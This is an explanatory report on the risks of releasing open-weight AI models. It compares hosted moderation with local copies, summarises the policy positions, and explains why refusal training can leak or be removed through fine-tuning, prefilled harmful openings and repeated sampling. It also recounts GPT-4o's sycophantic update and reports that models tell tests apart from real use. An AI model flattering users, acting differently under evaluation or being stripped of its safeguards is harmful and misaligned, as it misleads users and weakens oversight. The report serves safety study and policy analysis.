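# Risks of Releasing Open-Weight AI Models Without Access Moderation

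## How releasing a model's weights differs from running it as a service

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output, so anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, change it and pass it on. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. A hosted model stays on a provider's servers, and people reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The provider can apply access moderation, which consists of checking who is asking, screening requests and replies, keeping records, and changing or withdrawing the model.

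Open release lets outside researchers study a model directly, organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines, and developers adapt the model to languages and tasks that large companies neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts these as significant benefits and puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. But it also notes that nobody can withdraw a model once it is released, that its safeguards are easier to remove than a closed model's, and that people can use it without being monitored.

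### From weights to an assistant

Current language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is the strength of one connection. During training, a program shows the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. Training takes weeks or months, and the final weights are a long list of numbers. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 116.8 billion weights, which fit in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller model takes up 12.8 gibibytes and can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

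The first and most expensive stage of training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but only continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer it or produce more questions of the same kind. A second stage turns the base model into an assistant, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then has the model write its own responses to prompts, rates them on several measures (correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like them), and adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely.

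Refusal training belongs to this second stage. It teaches a model to decline harmful requests by the same means that teach it to be polite or to write working code. It changes some of the same billions of numbers that hold the model's other abilities, so there is no separate refusal component that a developer could lock. It also tends to suppress a harmful ability without removing it.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Most fine-tuning is harmless. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiological images, or a university on a language with few speakers. But fine-tuning works equally well on examples that reward compliance with harmful requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even fine-tuning with no bad intent can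 weaken a model's refusals. Their framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

Most open-weight models are not open source, although people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-written instructions from which anyone can rebuild and change the program. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would be to release the training data and training code along with the weights, under a licence that does not restrict use. Meta's Llama models have a restrictive licence and come with code for running them but not for training them, so the *International AI Safety Report* does not treat them as open source. The distinction matters to scientists who want to reproduce a model or find out why it behaves as it does, but it matters much less for access moderation,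 because the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune the model.

### The layers of moderation

A commercial chatbot contains more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Most moderation happens in the system around the model. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build and maintain the systems around the released weights.

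The table lists the layers roughly in the order in which a request meets them. Not every provider uses all eight.

| Layer | What the provider of a hosted model does | What remains on a local copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Account checks | Requires a login, sometimes proof of identity, and limits the number of requests | Nothing, apart from any check at the moment of download |
| 2. Input filter | Scans the request and can block it before the model receives it | Only a filter that the user chooses to run |
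| 3. The model's own refusal | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | The refusal training, which the user can alter |
| 4. Output filter | Scans the reply and can withhold it | Only a filter that the user chooses to run |
| 5. Logging | Stores requests and replies and looks for patterns of abuse | No record that reaches the developer |
| 6. Bans | Closes the accounts of people who break the rules | No account to close |
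| 7. Updates | Changes the filters, instructions or model for every user at once | New versions that the user is free to ignore |
| 8. Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Every existing copy, in working order |

A local copy, meaning downloaded weights on hardware the user controls, therefore keeps one of the eight layers. Any other protection that remains must also be in the weights, such as gaps in a model's knowledge where the developer left dangerous material out of the training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers can publish filters alongside a model, but that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them.

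Published filters still have three uses, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*: they guard against accidental harm, stop some unsophisticated misuse, and give companies that build products on open weights something ready-made to install. The duty to moderate has passed to these companies. OpenAI tells businesses that adopt gpt-oss that they may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. Microsoft and NVIDIA give enterprises the same warning in a joint paper. Once other organisations hold the weights, a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", as quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A careful company can rebuild most of the eight layers around its own copy, but someone the moderation was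 meant to stop can run the model without them.

### One harmful request, on a server and on a local copy

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot for help with something the provider's rules forbid. The request comes from an account, which the provider may already have restricted. An input filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise prohibited subjects, checks the text and may block it. If the request passes, the provider's server adds its own standing instructions (the system prompt) and runs the model, which has been trained to refuse such requests and probably will. If the model complies anyway, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The service can record the exchange whatever the outcome. If the same account keeps rewording the request, the provider can spot the pattern and close the account. If one of the wordings worked, the provider can adjust the filters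 or retrain the model so that it stops working for everyone.

All of these steps can fail. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues note that this, too, can override its refusals. Even when safeguards fail, a hosted service has a log of the attempts, so the provider can act before the next one.

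Now suppose that the same person has a local copy, perhaps downloaded months earlier and perhaps for a good reason. When they type the request, it isn't tied to an account, and no filter checks it unless they installed one. The model's refusal training still has an effect, so it may well refuse. This is the only obstacle, and the person can work on it for as long as they like. They can reword the request a thousand times without reaching a limit or alerting anyone, or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. They can also skip the technical work and download a copy that someone else has already altered, a route that Tse and colleagues stress because it gives an ordinary user the benefit of a professional team's skill. No output filter checks the answer, and no record leaves the machine. The developer doesn't learn of the exchange, so it doesn't know that there is anything to report or fix.

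Many legitimate users also want this absence of oversight. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists surveillance and the exposure of sensitive inputs among the drawbacks of hosted access. It adds that a hosted model, unlike a local copy, can change without notice. A clinic with patient records, for example, has good reason to prefer a local copy.

### An update that OpenAI could withdraw and a model that it could not

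Two OpenAI releases in 2025 show the value of the last two layers. On April 24, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and all users had it by the next day. The update made the model markedly sycophantic, so it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback. Late on April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the sycophancy, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

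Accounts differ on how serious the fault was. Casper and colleagues write that outside evaluation had found excessive sycophancy and encouragement of self-harm. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model supported delusions and "destructive ideas". OpenAI wrote that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It acknowledged a concern for mental health but did not mention self-harm. All three agree that the company judged the behaviour bad enough to undo.

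On August 5 of the same year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b after delaying the release for extra safety tests. OpenAI warned in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get around its refusals, and that the company would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have since appeared. According to Casper and colleagues, who draw the comparison with GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

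If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have a fault like GPT-4o's, OpenAI could have taken down its own download page and published a corrected version. Both steps would have helped somewhat, since the UK AI Security Institute expects that halting downloads slows a model's spread and that a better replacement makes it obsolete sooner. But copies already on other people's machines would have kept working, and their owners would have had no obligation to replace them and might not even have heard of the problem.

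The episode also shows a drawback of hosted models. OpenAI was able to remove the update everywhere in a day, but the same central control had let it install the update just as quickly, despite the misgivings of some of its own testers. Someone running a local copy of an older model would have been unaffected. The value of central control depends on whether the provider watches for problems and is willing to act on them.

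### Between closed and open

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes seven levels of access to AI models. At the four most closed levels, the developer keeps the weights. Outsiders may have no access to the model, use it only through a particular app, such as the image generator Midjourney, call it from other software through an API, or also fine-tune it through an API. At the other three levels, the developer releases the weights to the public, either alone, with data and code under some restrictions, or with data and code and no restrictions.

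A developer can also move along this range in stages, as Tse and colleagues say Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, citing the risk that the model's abilities could be used for harm. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. This account comes from the developer and a partner organisation, and it does not show that the tests found any problems. Staging is still sound, because while a model is available only through an API, the developer can see how people misuse it and decide against publishing the weights, a step that cannot be reversed.

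With gated downloads, the developer gives the weights only to approved people, such as academic researchers or auditors, who can then examine the model far more closely than an API allows. The developer checks users only once, before they download the weights. After that, users can copy the weights like any other file, so the developer depends on their honesty and computer security to keep the weights from spreading.

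Engineers have proposed split deployment, in which some of a model's layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. The user cannot run the model alone, and every request goes through the developer. Casper and colleagues consider this a possible intermediate step but warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the withheld part when it is small, and that constant traffic between device and server slows the model down. Another proposal, to release a model in encrypted form, currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

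The most common middle position between releasing weights and running a service arises without the developer planning it. Large models need expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Many users of large open-weight models therefore rely on a third-party host, a company that runs the published weights on its own machines and sells access. Like a developer that runs its own model as a service, the host can require accounts, limit and filter requests, keep logs and shut out abusers.

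A host may also choose not to moderate at all, since the developer cannot force it to, and a customer turned away by one host can try another. The cost of hardware is also a smaller barrier for some models than for others. Llama needed eight processors, which cost about $25,000 each by the same estimates, while the later gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with as much memory as one of those. Smaller models run on a personal computer, where the user decides whether to moderate them.

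## Three views on whether to release capable models

A developer can choose whether to publish a model's weights, but after publication, moderation depends on whoever runs the model. Hardly anyone objects to publishing weak models, so the dispute is about capable ones, which could do serious damage if misused. Some people would keep these models on the provider's servers, where access moderation works. Others would publish them by default. A third group would test each model first and decide based on the results.

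### Keeping capable models on the provider's servers

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, set out this position at length. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. They call one highly capable if it performs well across a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a human or better. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, argued more bluntly for much the same position. He is a former Meta employee who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Their combined argument runs as follows:

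1. A highly capable model could help someone cause extreme harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards or fine-tune it to be more dangerous. "No methods currently exist to reliably prevent this," Seger and colleagues wrote.
3. The developer can't monitor or limit what people do with a local copy.
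4. Publication equips groups that could never have built the model. Harris counts hundreds or even thousands of militaries, crime syndicates, terrorist organisations and similar groups worldwide. Most of them can't train anything close to the latest open-weight models, but they can easily download one.
5. Release has no "undo" function, and people who exploit a dangerous model have no reason to install a safer version.
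6. Developers can provide many of the benefits of openness at less risk, for instance by giving researchers and auditors special access.

Therefore, the most capable models should stay behind moderated access, at least at first.

Harris illustrated the second premise with a student of his, who took 15 minutes to install a version of Meta's Llama 2 on a laptop. Someone had already removed its safety features, and it answered questions about how to hurt people, though not always coherently.

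Seger and colleagues accept that openness helps people guard against misuse of ordinary software, since a volunteer can find a bug, someone else can write a patch, and users can install it. They expect openness to favour attackers more with capable AI models. Finding a model's flaws takes more time and money, the remedies are often complicated and hard to apply, and people who have built products on the model may never adopt them. Open weights can also expose other companies' models to attack. In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models to develop an attack that also worked against the hosted models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

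The two works differ on how much to restrict. Seger and colleagues wrote about models they expected soon. They thought openness had brought net benefits for most software and AI up to then, and that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. They also allowed that a model too risky to release at first might become safe to release later, as society became better prepared.

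Harris wanted governments to pause all new open-weight releases until removing a model's safety features took about as much effort as training a similar model from scratch. He also proposed licences for higher-risk models and suggested several criteria, any one of which would qualify a model as higher-risk. One criterion, having more than 10 billion weights, would cover even the smaller gpt-oss model. But Harris, too, would let developers publish models if they could show that nobody could repurpose them for harm. In a shorter version of his argument for IEEE Spectrum (2024), he added that no single entity should act as gatekeeper to the technology.

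In 2023, the first premise was largely a forecast. Seger and colleagues cited an estimate by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that AI could give real help to people trying to misuse biology within two or three years. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could detect this, ban the accounts and report them partly because Claude is a hosted model. That month, Anthropic also argued that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Neither statement describes a completed attack, and both come from a company that sells closed models. Still, more evidence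 supports the premise than in 2023.

Few people publicly defend a general policy of keeping capable models closed. In August 2026, the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* asked who was leading the opposition to open weights and answered, "Nobody's admitted to it." The blogger found most AI safety organisations quietly neutral and knew of none that made the issue central to its campaigning, though he invited corrections. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open-weight models, but they treated this as a side effect. Some members of the Trump administration leaned towards restrictions because of the rivalry with China, but had not asked for a full ban.

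Campaigners for AI safety have been more concerned with how fast the most advanced models develop. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of July 28 in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing that development. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) wants to stop it altogether because he fears that AI systems will improve themselves beyond human control. But he sees no need to ban open weights, because he thinks current open-weight models are not capable enough to improve themselves and smaller laboratories lack the computing power. He discloses that he works for a company that runs open-weight models for customers.

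Elizabeth Seger told the Carnegie Council that the choice between completely open and closed systems is a false dichotomy. By October 2026, when she was at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, she described preventing "mass concentration of power" as the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*.

The position survives mainly as a business practice. According to the same summary, the top eight models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed in October 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models, but none of them publicly asks for a law requiring everyone else to do the same.

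The shortage of advocates for restricting open weights doesn't refute the argument, because some people stay silent for tactical reasons. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten doubts that open weights can last, but he doesn't campaign against them because he thinks safety advocates would lose to a strong coalition and waste influence they need for other causes. A national ban would also have limited reach because, as he notes, the best open-weight models come from China.

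### Releasing openly

The coalition made its case to American policymakers in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, 2026. The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, IBM and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Willison counted 235 signatories by August 2, and Anthropic was not among them.

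A week before the letter, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Policymakers in Washington responded by raising the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that the signatories mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. They appealed to American competitiveness and the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Their argument has six premises:

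1. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
2. When many people can examine a model, they find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Open-source software has shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".
3. Closed models are not safe by default. They "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".
4. If only a few companies control advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure, and weak competition leaves the gains "concentrated in a few hands".
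5. Organisations that hold the weights control their own data, adapt the model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier.
6. Release carries "real and distinct risks", because published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". But protections should answer "real and demonstrated harms".

Therefore, developers should remain free to publish weights, and policymakers should avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

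The sixth premise contains much of the factual case for keeping models closed. Nvidia and its co-signatories accept it and even add that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they disagree about what follows. Much of their disagreement depends on the comparison with open-source software.

The comparison with software works well for finding flaws. Researchers who have the weights can attack a model with the same tools as a real adversary and study internal activity that an API doesn't show, as Tse and colleagues note. The comparison works less well for repairing flaws, partly because most developers withhold the training data that might explain them. Also, most software users want flaws patched, whereas someone exploiting a flaw in a model wants to keep it.

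The signatories' demand for "demonstrated harms" means that people would demonstrate harm only after copies of a model had spread. Astral Codex Ten still defends waiting, arguing that governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly once one begins. Criminals who use open-weight models for hacking might cause billions of dollars of damage, which would provoke a ban long before society collapsed. Bioterrorism is more frightening, but most past attempts killed nobody, and AI would double an attacker's effectiveness before increasing it a thousandfold. On this view, a small attack would alert governments before a large one became possible.

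The main weakness of this argument, which the blogger acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no small attack before a catastrophic one. Releases are also irreversible. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every published model in circulation, so waiting is safe only if those models are much less dangerous than the ones the ban would stop.

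The signatories wrote mostly about businesses and institutions, but individuals also have reasons to want a local copy. It keeps their questions private and lets them decide what the model may say. If people come to rely on AI for much of their work and thinking, a hosted model's provider gains a great deal of power over them, because it decides which requests they may make. Astral Codex Ten calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be the user's property, and compares the alternatives to being "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Jeffries argues more angrily in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, accusing supporters of restriction of thinking that ordinary people are "too stupid to be trusted with powerful models".

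Governments can interfere with hosted models too. The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models until the end of June 2026. According to some experts cited in Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), these restrictions and a delay to an OpenAI model increased global demand for Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said that developers increasingly saw a "significant risk" in relying solely on American hosted models. His organisation later wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the risk is real. For a country without its own leading AI company, open weights are a safeguard against a single government that could "switch off national capability overnight", as Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* puts it.

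Seger and colleagues suggest another way to spread power: giving the public a democratic say in how companies develop and govern AI. This might address the worry about a few dominant firms, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to any outside control over their own tools, because the majority would still decide what that person may ask. The freedom argument is strongest where users risk harm only to themselves or want to discuss unpopular ideas, and much weaker where the output helps them injure others.

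### Letting tests decide

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the letter on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he wanted governments to make safety tests compulsory. His argument is roughly this:

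1. Open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".
2. An open-weight model that does have dangerous capabilities may be riskier than a closed one, because its developer loses control of it.
3. People cannot settle by assumption whether a model is dangerous or whether its release would help defenders more than attackers.
4. Tests before release can answer these questions while the developer can still act on the result.
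5. A ban on American companies' use of open-weight models would miss its target, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Therefore, "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing".

Amodei disputes two of the letter's premises. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

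He also proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. These measures mainly address his larger fear that authoritarian governments will build AI more powerful than America's. He considers it irrelevant to that fear whether those governments publish their models. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

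Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails mandatory testing. Astral Codex Ten calls his statement ambiguous for this reason, and reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If every sufficiently capable model failed, and failure meant no release, mandatory testing would have the same effect as a rule that keeps such models closed.

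Proposals for tiered release are more specific about what should happen after a model is tested. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should release models only as widely as the evidence of safety justifies. They say developers currently apply their own standards, with inconsistent results. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an open-weight update of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on overall capability benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so this doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous, but it does show how much depended on each company's own judgment.

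Under their proposal, most models could remain openly available. A model that exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data only with approved users. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Government AI safety institutes would take the lead in developing the thresholds and tests.

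Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model, and the developer can publish the weights in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further protections, so the developer releases the model in stages, gives vetted users access or offers an API while it evaluates the weights. In the red zone, the model has crossed a threshold that the framework treats as unacceptable, and the developer suspends the release.

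To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after expert modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors outweigh society's ability to withstand harm. Tse and colleagues therefore set a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones, whose providers can still intervene. The threshold can rise as hospitals, software companies and governments prepare. However, people in less prepared countries can download the model too, and a release that Britain could withstand might still be dangerous there.

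Advocates of testing must also decide whether to judge a model by its abilities or by how it compares with the best models available. Tse and colleagues confine their framework to models that approach or match the current frontier, and recommend lighter checks for those well below it. Seger and colleagues avoided the word "frontier". As the best models improve, a dangerous model can fall behind them without becoming less dangerous. Comparing a model with existing tools helps developers avoid pointless restrictions, but it can also let the accepted level of danger rise with each release. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative risk.

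Much depends on who runs the tests and how good the tests are. OpenAI tested deliberately altered versions of gpt-oss before release, but Özcan and colleagues object in *Beyond the Binary* that the company judged the results by its own framework and without external oversight. They also note that Meta published no assessment of its Llama 4 models against its own safety framework. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results harder to trust. A poor test could itself do harm if it led people to treat a dangerous model as safe.

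The proposed tests also leave out some harms. Anthropic wants tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, where alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. Tse and colleagues adopt red lines that also cover chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Neither list includes child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or content that encourages self-harm. Yet Harris's main examples of what one person with limited technical skill could already do with open-weight models in 2023 were making CSAM and sexual images of people who had not consented. A model could pass every test on either list and still be usable for making such images.

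### Commercial interests

Axios observed that a company's source of income often helps predict its position on open release. Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, so it profits when more organisations run their own models. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Hindustan Times argues that the company's open Llama models undercut competitors without hurting that business. Chinese laboratories also have commercial reasons for openness. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) describes their releases as "strategic openness", a way to attract developers to their products, push down prices and gain geopolitical influence. It reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro costs less than a twentieth as much per task as GPT 5.5 on certain benchmarks.

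Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open-weight models threaten its prices as it prepares to go public. Critics accuse it of exaggerating the risks to protect its business, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Amodei replies that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this has never been his goal. Compulsory testing would also apply to Anthropic's models, but Hindustan Times contends that his proposals as a whole favour companies that already own large amounts of computing power.

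OpenAI has interests on both sides. It sells closed models, publishes the open-weight gpt-oss models and signed the July letter, which defends distillation as a common technique. Yet it has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of OpenAI's terms. The Decoder also mentions claims that OpenAI still lobbies against open weights, but gives no evidence for them. Z.AI, which supports tiered release, also has an interest in the debate, since it helped write a framework that it could use to judge its own releases.

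These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they also make admissions that go against them more credible. Nvidia and Meta, which gain from openness, concede that developers lose control of published weights. Anthropic concedes that harmless open-weight models are a public good, even though open-weight models compete with its own.

### The disputed questions

Much of the disagreement is over seven questions. Most are factual, although some also require weighing one person's freedom against another's safety.

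1. Does refusal training survive release? If it did, a local copy would keep declining harmful requests, and the case for moderated access would lose much of its force. Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that nothing could reliably protect it. The signatories of the July letter expect outside researchers to improve safeguards over time.
2. Can developers keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place? If so, a model could pass strict tests and still be safe after people modified it. If not, stricter tests would mostly lead to fewer releases.
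3. How have open-weight image models affected the production of CSAM? These models don't have to be anywhere near the frontier to do harm, so rules that cover only the most capable models may miss them.
4. Do text models produce self-harm content, and how much of it does moderation stop? The person at risk is often the user, so this question tests the argument that adults should decide for themselves what a tool may say.
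5. What do logs reveal, and what do people lose when nobody keeps them? Harris counts monitoring as a protection. Someone who wants to ask a private question may count it as the main reason to use a local copy.
6. How much harm does open release add to what people can already do with other tools, and does it help defenders as much as attackers? Amodei and the signatories contradict each other on the second part, and each side's policy depends on the answer.
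7. What can hosting sites and laws still control after release? If they can keep dangerous versions away from most people, irreversibility matters less. If they can't, nearly everything depends on the decision to publish.

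## Why refusal training leaks and can be undone

Refusal training can fail in two ways after release. An unaltered model, whether hosted or run locally, sometimes answers a request that its developer trained it to refuse. This is called safety-alignment leakage, and it matters more when people can ask as often as they like without anyone noticing. Anyone who has the weights can also tamper with them so that the model almost never refuses, which makes repeated asking unnecessary.

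### What refusal training changes

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. A base model has learned these probabilities from an enormous amount of text, including any about chemistry, fraud or breaking into computers. Refusal training adjusts the probabilities so that, after a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal become much more likely and those that begin an answer much less likely.

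Refusal training leaves most of a model's underlying knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first stage of training, and that developers find it hard to remove or substantially change that knowledge afterwards. A model that refuses to explain something may therefore still be able to explain it.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply refusal training has its effect. They took 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer, and compared the probabilities that an assistant and its base model gave to each token of that answer. In small versions of both Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the assistant differed sharply from its base model over the first few tokens and much less after that.

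The assistants' refusals were also formulaic. Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The base models had no refusal training, but when the researchers made them start their replies with an apology, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had already learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with an apology seldom continues with instructions. A developer can therefore make a model appear safe by training it to do little more than open its replies to harmful requests with a refusal.

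Refusal training is weak when a reply begins with something other than a refusal. As the researchers made the start of a reply longer and more harmful, the assistants' rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to more than 50%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the models are trained. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, since nobody naturally writes half of a dangerous recipe and then declines to finish it. When the developer later rates the model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the middle of a harmful answer, so the developer rarely gets to penalise one.

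Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal activity. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds that they share a core but also have distinct internal patterns. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms. A model can answer a request even when its internal activity marks the request as harmful.

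Developers can extend the effect of refusal training further into a reply. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply starts to comply and then refuses, and the resulting model often held up better against common tricks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger effect from a different method. Across three models, that method suppressed the text of unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded. Training of this kind should reduce leakage, but it still works by suppressing harmful text, and a person with the weights can try to train that suppression away.

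### How often an unaltered model leaks

Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Suppose a model answers a certain harmful request 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is about 63%. After 300 attempts, it is about 95%.

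If a provider sees these attempts and closes the account after ten of them, the chance of success falls to about 10%, although a persistent person may open another account. With a local copy, no one monitors the attempts, so the user can make thousands.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models this way, using 313 harmful requests written in plain language, with no tricks to get around refusals. They first took each model's single most predictable answer to every request, then drew 10,000 random answers per request. Another model, trained for the purpose, judged which answers were harmful.

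| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In a model's name, a number followed by B gives its size in billions of weights. A single try is a poor guide to how a model will behave under persistent questioning. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B differ by less than a percentage point in the first column and by 47 points in the second.

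These results call for caution because the judge could make a mistake on any of the 10,000 answers to a request. If it misread one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, it would wrongly flag about 63% of the requests. However, it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo 3 7B. If it misreads every model's refusals about equally often, its error rate is at most about one in 50,000, so mistakes alone could not explain most of the Llama or Qwen results.

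The 1% in the worked example also depends on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Repetition also helps a user much more with some requests than with others. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave no harmful answer to about a quarter of the requests in 10,000 tries.

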